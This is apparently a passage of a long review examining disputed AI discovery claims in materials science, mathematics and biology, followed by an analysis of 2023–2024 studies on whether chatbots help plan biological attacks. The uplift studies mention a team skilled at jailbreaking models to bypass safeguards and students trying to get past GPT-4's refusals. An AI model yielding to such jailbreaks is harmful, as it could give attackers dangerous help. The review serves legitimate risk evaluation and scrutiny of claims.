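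But some of the disagreement is about what was in the samples. Szymanski and colleagues report that they could fit the patterns of their 36 successes satisfactorily only by including the target. The critics had provisionally matched all 18 phosphates to known materials, some of which were different compounds rather than disordered versions of the target. Measuring the samples' chemical composition could help, and so could X-ray measurements on single crystals, which give more information than those on powders. The corrected paper recommends adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future laboratories of this kind.

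In a table in the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound for each of the 57 targets, and they found none for 13. Even if all four inconclusive results were successes, the A-Lab made only 4 of these 13 (31%), compared with 82% of the other 44. Some difference is to be expected, since the recipe software worked best for targets that resembled known compounds, but a robot that finds new materials has to succeed with compounds nobody has reported. Leeman and colleagues also disputed the X-ray evidence for the 4 successes among the 13.

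## Discovery claims: results already known and proofs released before checking

A claim that an AI system has discovered something can be wrong because the result is false, because someone found it earlier, or because people contributed more than the announcement suggests. Critics had already disputed the novelty of GNoME's crystals and the A-Lab's powders. Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of discoveries in mathematics and biology, and critics challenged them on all three grounds.

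A person or a program can check a proof step by step. Novelty is harder to establish, because a search can find an earlier result but can't prove that none exists. To find out how much the AI system did by itself, outsiders would need its prompts, logs and training data, which companies seldom release in full.

### Ten old solutions to Erdős problems

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He gave the example of Erdős problem 339, which the model had "solved" by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Bubeck himself put "solved" in quotation marks, so readers were unlikely to mistake his post for a claim of new mathematics.

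Mark Sellke, a mathematician, followed with a post about ten problems "listed as open" and reported significant partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). Weil's post then wrongly described the ten as newly solved problems that had all been open for decades. The phrase "found solutions" made this mistake easier because it can mean either working out a proof or coming across one in a journal. The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck used the phrase too, although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

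Bloom, a mathematician, marks a problem as open on his website if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. In his post, Weil took the label to mean that nobody had published a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Nusca reported the deletion and the apologies on 20 October, eight days after Bubeck's accurate post.

GPT-5's literature searches were still useful, and Bloom called them impressive enough without exaggeration. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, sees this kind of work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Such searches help most where the papers are scattered or use different terms for the same thing.

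A company can mistake known results for discoveries even when every proof is correct, because a list of open problems may include some that have already been solved. Suppose a list marks 600 problems as open, but 30 of them have published solutions that its maintainer missed. A model correctly solves half of those 30, because it can find the papers or was trained on them, and 1% of the other 570. It would produce about 21 correct solutions, and 15 of them would be old, even though only 5% of the listed problems had old solutions. A company that checked the proofs but not the literature would announce all 21 as discoveries. The model might also reproduce an argument from its training data without naming the source, so even the person who prompted it might not know the solution was old.

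Later models did solve open Erdős problems. Two enthusiasts obtained a solution with GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI announced a counterexample in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra then solved a few of the 68 open Erdős problems in a set compiled by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, though most of the set remained unsolved. By September 2026, a smaller version of Weil's claim was therefore true of Astra, but it had been false of GPT-5.

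Even new solutions drew complaints about earlier work. A reader on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted a mathematician who, commenting on the May result, said that the literature already contained closely related ideas and that the AI-written paper didn't reference them properly. This is a milder charge than the one against Weil, because the theorem can be new even if some of the ideas behind it aren't.

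### What a computer check of a proof guarantees

By 1 August 2026, OpenAI had released ten more results from an internal version of Astra. It said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and that each result cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Some mathematicians also criticised the work's academic rigour, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

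These ten results came with formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI used Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write both a theorem and its proof. Lean's kernel, a small central program, checks that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions or a few basic axioms. It applies the same rules to every line, whereas a human referee may lose concentration during a long paper.

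Checking a proof in Lean makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely if the code contains no shortcuts. The command "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, so everything built on that step also passes. Another command hands part of the checking to the compiler, so users also have to trust that much larger piece of software. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an analysis by the software company noze, found neither command in the ten main files, which relied only on three standard axioms.

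Lean's kernel can't check whether the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about, so a person has to read the translation of the conjecture into Lean. For example, a correct translation of the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 says that for every number n there are primes p and p + 2 with p larger than n. If the translator forgets the condition that p must be larger than n, then 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every n. Lean will accept this proof because the statement is true, even though it isn't the conjecture.

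A successful check also does not establish whether the theorem is new, whether it matters or who thought of it. A valid Lean proof of one of the ten Erdős problems from October 2025 would not have made Weil's post correct.

### 722 manuscripts and one sign error

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub. They contained claimed proofs of famous conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. Less than 24 hours later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

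The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result together with its consequences or alternative proofs. The 722 manuscripts therefore represent fewer than 722 separate discoveries. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot.

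The three manuscripts in OpenAI's batch were withdrawn because of a sign error that broke an argument in one of them. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument, so their proofs failed too, even if their own steps were sound. In a simplified example of such an error, a proof needs a quantity to be zero and gets there by cancelling two terms, 5 and −5. If the second term should have been +5, the total is 10 and the proof fails.

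The risk of error grows with the number of papers a result relies on. If each paper independently has a 2% chance of a serious error, a paper that relies on ten others has only about an 80% chance of being sound (0.98 to the power of 11). Ordinary mathematics has the same weakness, but an important paper has usually been read for years before anyone builds a long chain of results on it, whereas an AI system can write the whole chain in one batch. Infobae (2026) reported in October that Alex Townsend of Cornell University said he wasn't surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts, and that he thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first.

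Formal verification protects against such chains because Lean also requires a proof of every result that a theorem relies on, unless the code declares that result as an axiom. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family had one main result, about 156 would be verified and 216 unverified. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. The two figures may measure different things, and OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs.

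OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and dependencies, and fix an outdated citation. The withdrawals are consistent with the company's warning from the start that results without a Lean version could contain errors, but they show that its headline count included work it had not finished checking.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on Scientific American, credits experts. The Infobae report, from 29 November, more than seven weeks after the release, still gives the number of withdrawals as three.

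OpenAI knows of errors it couldn't repair in three of the 722 manuscripts, or about 0.4%, but that figure depends on how many people have looked for errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one came with a Lean check.

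Poor writing slows checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he read, at least of how they cited other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a show of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

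There is less evidence about how the model produced the results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised treating this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. That would be an achievement in itself, but it would also mean that the 4,000 problems were not all ones on which mathematicians had been stuck. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

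### The Navier–Stokes proof and its force

OpenAI had faced doubts about another proof a month earlier. On 8 September 2026, it announced on a call with reporters that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Stan (2026) covered the announcement under the headline *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI published a write-up of the proof and a version in Lean the same day.

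Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. Their confidence came mainly from Lean. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code had compiled as expected but that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to gain any understanding from it.

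The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with div u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any external force, such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point after a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

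According to OpenAI's theorem, for any viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a limited region, that acts on a fluid initially at rest and makes the fluid's top speed grow without limit as time approaches 1, while the total energy stays finite. In the flow the model constructed, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

The proof constructs the flow first, starting from a shrinking vortex that nearly satisfies the equations and adding rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels most of the error. After further corrections, the remaining error is smooth and serves as the force f. This method always gives a force for a given flow, but the difficulty is keeping that force smooth while the speed goes to infinity.

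To see why this matters, suppose a single number u has to equal 1/(1 − t) at each time t, so it becomes infinite at t = 1.

| Equation | Force needed | What causes the blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| u′ = −u + f | f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 | The force |
| u′ = u² + f | f = 0 | The equation itself |

OpenAI's result lies between these two. The force isn't zero, but it never becomes infinite, so it can't produce the infinite speed by itself.

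Some experts say OpenAI solved a less interesting version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Most of them wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without any outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but not the main problem for the Navier–Stokes equations. The mathematician Diego Córdoba defended the use of a force, saying that all known fluids are under some kind of external force.

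The official rules favour OpenAI. Charles Fefferman's problem statement from 2000 offers four alternatives, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. Alternatives C and D, the breakdown cases, allow a smooth force, so The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* was wrong to say that the prize specifies the version without a force. OpenAI said which alternatives it had proved, although the opening paragraph of its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) mentions a singularity but not a force. The alternatives without a force remain open.

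Later in September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) found in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that the force can't simply be removed. OpenAI's flow is perfectly symmetric around an axis inside a small core, but not outside it. Suppose the force were real analytic, which means that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. Zero force and uniform gravity are both analytic. The flow would then be analytic too, so the symmetry of the core would extend to the whole flow. But a fully symmetric flow that obeys OpenAI's limits on how fast it grows can't blow up. The force therefore has to be of a more contrived kind that can be exactly zero in one place and not in another.

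Howlett concluded that OpenAI's method can never solve the version without a force, barring a completely new idea. The theorem is a little narrower, since it covers only flows that have both the symmetric core and the specified growth limits. It doesn't rule out a different construction that lacks one of them. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) reports that another manuscript already claims a blow-up with no force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Friction tends to smooth a flow out, so this doesn't settle the Navier–Stokes case.

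*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that no independent referee had verified OpenAI's proof as of 12 September. Constantin and colleagues say they don't claim to have verified it. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren have since worked through the argument. In September they rewrote the first half as a readable paper, in which they called the work a major advance on the problem. They covered the rest in November in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026). They claim no original contribution, but their two papers are useful as a check because they follow OpenAI's argument from beginning to end. Other mathematicians have begun to build on the theorem. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) uses it to obtain many more forces that cause a breakdown.

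### Buckmaster and Alpöge's earlier work

The dispute over credit is further from being resolved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in his spare time, had proved that solutions to the Euler equations with a smooth force can blow up. They had used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude in the work. Many in the field saw the result as a step towards Navier–Stokes. The dates below come from OpenAI's and Buckmaster's statements, as reported by NPR and Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*.

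| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and decides to try its own model on all those still open |
| 3rd | Buckmaster tells a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumours probably refer to his work with Alpöge |
| 6th | Buckmaster speaks to that mathematician and to Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's effort |
| 7th | Buckmaster and Alpöge post rough drafts of three papers, about 245 pages in all, and Buckmaster publishes a complaint |
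| 8th | OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof |

Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it admitted. He told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence, and that the AI agents, rather than people, might have been the ones who knew. Bubeck denied it. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," he said at the press briefing, according to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He also said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

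OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The similarity would be stronger evidence of copying if either side had invented the method, but Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it over the previous few years. With a third author, they had already published a blow-up result for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened friction, and a model with access to the literature could have started there. However, Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" was working on this approach. By Bubeck's own account, OpenAI's system developed the proof over the weekend of 5 and 6 September, and Buckmaster says news of his and Alpöge's result had reached the company before then.

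Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained drafts of their project. He said he was told that the model had not looked up user data, but got no answer about training. OpenAI later said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its public release. The company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In a test, this would count as possible data leakage. Such leakage is hard to investigate from outside because a trained model has no record of which documents an idea came from.

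Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had offered to list him as an author on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reported that Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms. OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations and says it will not claim the $1 million prize.

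Even if nobody copied anything, the rumours gave OpenAI a valuable hint that a famous problem might be within reach of current methods. They prompted an effort that grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000. The agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and NPR estimated the cost at $6 million to $10 million. All of this is compatible with OpenAI's claim that its system produced the proof. Showing that the system needed only the problem statement would require the full prompts and logs.

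### Anthropic's enzyme system

Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic faced a similar complaint in biology. On 23 September 2026, it said its AI model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a "Claude-led discovery" and suspected it could be a new mechanism for editing genes.

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search and picked out about 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to the 20 most compelling. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, an agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial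 system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART.

The gene-editing part of the claim has the least support. The researchers had not determined what ART does or published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Amodei had said only that the company suspected gene editing, which fairly described the evidence, but shares in gene-editing companies still fell after the announcement.

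Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. His account appeared in a New York Times report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic had named the array of RNA molecules that accompanies the enzyme as Claude's key contribution. Mestre said his group had found the array more than a year earlier but had not yet published the finding.

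He had also used Claude regularly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of manuscripts about the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He worried that Anthropic had trained later versions of Claude on this material. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier published work on the ART system.

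This is a firmer denial about training data than OpenAI's, though outsiders can't check either. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no evidence has emerged that Mestre's drafts reached the model. His group analysed data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself, so the group and the AI could well have found the same pattern separately.

Anthropic's answer about published work doesn't refute Mestre's claim to have been first, because he never said that he had published. Scientists usually give credit to whoever publishes first, and by that standard Anthropic could reasonably call the system new. It had also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. But if Mestre's account is right, people had already found the pattern without AI, and the achievement is mostly speed. Anthropic says that such an analysis can take an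 experienced scientist weeks to months.

### What mathematicians ask of AI companies

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement that criticised OpenAI for announcing the Navier–Stokes result without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group, now at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but gave it no say over how fast the company pursues new results.

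The group published its recommendations on 29 September. It asked companies to release results promptly, through the usual academic channels, and to name the model, the prompts, the computing cost and the problems attempted. It also asked them not to turn mathematical results into marketing exercises, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

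OpenAI followed part of this advice a week later when it released its 722 manuscripts. It gave the approximate number of problems attempted and the average computing cost, and published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. It didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, or name the model. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

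Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could then see whether the successes were spread across hard problems or came mostly from easier ones that few people had tried.

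## Early biological warnings and the attack-planning studies of 2023 and 2024

Between June and October 2023, researchers at MIT and at the US research nonprofit RAND, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, warned that chatbots could help people make biological weapons. The MIT and RAND researchers had no results from a control group, so they could not tell how much a chatbot adds to a search engine. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a randomised study comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant difference.

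### What the three warnings claimed

The MIT warning came from a one-hour classroom exercise, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four non-scientists asked GPT-4 and other chatbots for help obtaining a virus that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, pointed the groups to published methods and proposed ways around their lack of laboratory skills.

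Soice and colleagues wrote that their results "demonstrate that artificial intelligence can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks", but also that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attributed the shortfall more to gaps in public knowledge about suitable viruses than to limits of the models, and predicted that chatbots would make such viruses widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them.

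Seven weeks later, Amodei (2023) gave a similar warning to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. Anthropic had by then spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts, according to The Washington Times (2023). Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. AI tools at the time could fill in some of these steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably", Fox News reported. He saw a substantial risk, extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces". Reuters reported that he called this a "medium-term" risk and said AI was not yet capable of helping to build such a weapon.

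RAND published an interim report in October. According to RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), the initial findings were that language models could produce worrying outputs that might help someone plan an attack, but that it "remains to be seen" whether this added to the harmful information already online.

| Warning | Claim about existing models | Claim about the future |
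|---|---|---|
| MIT exercise, June 2023 | Chatbots can guide non-scientists towards identifying and acquiring known viruses, but not towards reliably causing a pandemic | Chatbots will make pandemic viruses widely accessible once scientists have credibly identified them |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI tools can fill in some of the missing steps, incompletely and unreliably | There is a substantial risk that systems expected in two to three years will fill in all of them |
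| RAND interim report, October 2023 | Models can produce outputs that might help with planning, with an unknown advantage over the internet | Attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI tools |

Some of the press dropped these qualifications. On the day of RAND's newsletter, Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) said that chatbots without working safeguards could give "in-depth, accurate instructions" for such attacks, a much stronger claim than RAND had made.

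Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought even the interim report oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon, according to DailyAI. A chatbot might save a little time over a search engine, he wrote in November, but its user would still need to know how to do the hard laboratory work. RAND's final report later tested the comparison with a search engine, but not the need for laboratory skill.

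### The missing control arm

Soice and colleagues did not have a group try the same task with search engines alone, so nobody knows whether such a group would have found the same viruses and papers within the hour. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices while their group questioned the chatbots, so the exercise mixed the two sources of information.

Soice and colleagues judged that the chatbots recommended the published methods an expert would have picked. This is good evidence that the answers were relevant. Because the methods were published, the information was already public, which makes the comparison with a search engine more important.

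The participants had no technical background in biology, but they had heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, so they may have known better than most people what to ask. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their study was a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. They based their paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour.

Adding three groups that used only search engines would have made the exercise fairer, but hardly conclusive. Even if all three chatbot groups had succeeded and all three search groups had failed, the p-value would have been 0.1, too high for statistical significance.

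RAND's interim report described a study design that included teams with only internet access, but it came out before there were results to compare. It therefore gave examples of what the models had written but no measure of whether the models helped.

Amodei was the only one of the three to claim that existing models offered knowledge people couldn't find on Google. That is a claim about uplift, though a small one, because he qualified it with the words "incompletely and unreliably."

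### RAND's randomised study

RAND announced its final results on 25 January 2024 in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* For the study, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three researchers play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. They prepared four fictional scenarios, each with its own attackers, aims and resources. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and a third had LLM B. Teams were randomly assigned to these conditions, and RAND did not disclose which models it used.

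These 12 teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours, which is far closer to a real attempt than one hour in a classroom. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. They scored each plan separately at first. Then they met for two days, where the experts with the lowest and highest scores for a plan explained their reasons before everyone gave a final score. Mouton and colleagues combined the average scores for biology and operations into a single figure:

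viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula, the geometric mean, gives a lower score to a plan that is strong in one part and weak in the other. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, but scores of 5 and 1 give only 2.2. An attack needs both parts to work, so a simple average would have overrated a well-organised plan based on bad biology.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
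|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than teams with the internet alone (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that RAND classed as satisfactory.

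The chat logs and interviews suggest why the chatbots helped so little. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. One team said the model "just saves time". LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. Mouton and colleagues reviewed all the logs and found no output that gave a team a meaningful advantage. The most troubling outputs generally matched what anyone could find online.

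### The team of experienced chatbot users

During the study, the researchers noticed that teams were struggling to get useful answers. They added a team highly experienced with language models and skilled at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Its members had no special background in biology or military operations. The team worked on scenario 3 with LLM B and scored 5.24, the best result of any team. The regular team with the same model and scenario scored 3.24, and the team with only the internet scored 3.57.

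Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The new team started and finished late, so only four experts judged its plan, and they did not hold the usual discussion. That discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by a little more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point from the new team's score would leave it at about 4.7, still second among all the plans.

After reading the logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the academic literature rather than to the chatbot, and concluded that jailbreaking had not influenced the result. They argued that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

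Two other extra teams fit this reading. Their members had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25 despite having chatbots. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also took the late team's result to mean that a team's members probably matter more than its access to a model.

This explanation is plausible, but RAND's design could not test it. The late team, like the MIT groups, had no control arm, because no team with the same skills worked without a chatbot. The late team's score does not show that jailbreaking makes a chatbot dangerous, and the team's account of its work cannot rule that out.

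### OpenAI's study of experts and students

Six days after RAND's announcement, OpenAI published a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI said it ran the experiment because the MIT exercise, statements from Anthropic and other work had shown that models could supply dangerous information, but not that they made it easier to get than the internet did. The only study OpenAI knew of that had made this comparison was RAND's.

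OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, got GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Most finished in a little over three hours.

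An outside specialist graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist confirmed the grades. Accuracy, which measured whether an answer included the key steps, rose by 0.88 points among experts with GPT-4 and by 0.25 points among students with it. Completeness, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 points among the experts and 0.41 among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the tasks feel easier.

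The experts' larger gain does not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because the two groups used different versions of the model. OpenAI gave the experts a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

Writing style may also explain part of the gain in completeness. Language models tend to produce long answers, whereas people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not separate this effect from a real improvement.

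### The dispute over the significance threshold

Whether OpenAI's result counts as null depends on a statistical correction. The company compared the groups on several measures, for each task and for both experts and students. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a "significant" difference by luck. With ten independent tests of a model that has no effect, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 threshold is

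1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.005.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, which would not have required the correction. Critics, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, objected to the stricter threshold. According to Walsh, they mainly questioned whether the correction was appropriate, because without it the study would have presented the chatbot as a potential aid to an attacker.

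The objection has some merit. Bonferroni's method reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, which a safety test is meant to catch. OpenAI made much the same point, writing that in this field missing a danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm. Total accuracy is also an obvious measure for summarizing the experiment, not one that someone found by searching through the data.

But dropping the correction is justified only if the researchers chose total accuracy as their main measure before they saw the results. The correction exists to prevent researchers from picking a measure afterwards because it passes. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement and, when scores improve, give half the p-value of the more common two-sided test. A result that just passes at 0.05 on a one-sided test would therefore have a p-value of almost 0.10 on a two-sided test.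 The uncorrected result is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people, but not firm evidence that GPT-4 helps.

OpenAI's headline finding was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" claims more than the data support. The measured gain for experts was 0.88 points, but the results fit a true gain of about 1.76 points as well as they fit no gain. Further down, OpenAI said more carefully that the unrestricted GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats, and that it was unsure how much an increase of this size would matter in practice.

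### How much the null results can rule out

RAND's study was small for its research question. Across both models, chatbot teams scored 0.22 points lower than internet-only teams (p = 0.64). RAND's published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. For LLM A alone, the interval is much wider, from about 1.8 points lower to 2 points higher. The study therefore provides some evidence against a large benefit from chatbots in general, but very little evidence about LLM A in particular.

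Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point, but that is roughly the smallest measured difference that would have been statistically significant. If chatbots raised scores by one point, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time, so the study's power to detect such an effect was about 50%. The customary 80% would require a true improvement of about 1.4 points. Scores among the four internet-only teams differed by up to 1.33 points.

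RAND's study could therefore easily have missed a gain like the one OpenAI measured among experts, if the two scales are roughly comparable. OpenAI's study had more people, but OpenAI admitted that it could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each arm and no correction for multiple comparisons, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. Making the significance threshold ten times stricter raises that minimum to about one standard deviation.

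Both studies had problems that more participants would not have fixed. The warnings were mainly about people without training, but most of RAND's teams were meant to include somebody with experience in biology. The two teams closest to novices both had chatbots, so they could not be compared with similar teams that had none. The students in OpenAI's study were older and better educated than intended, with a median age of 25.

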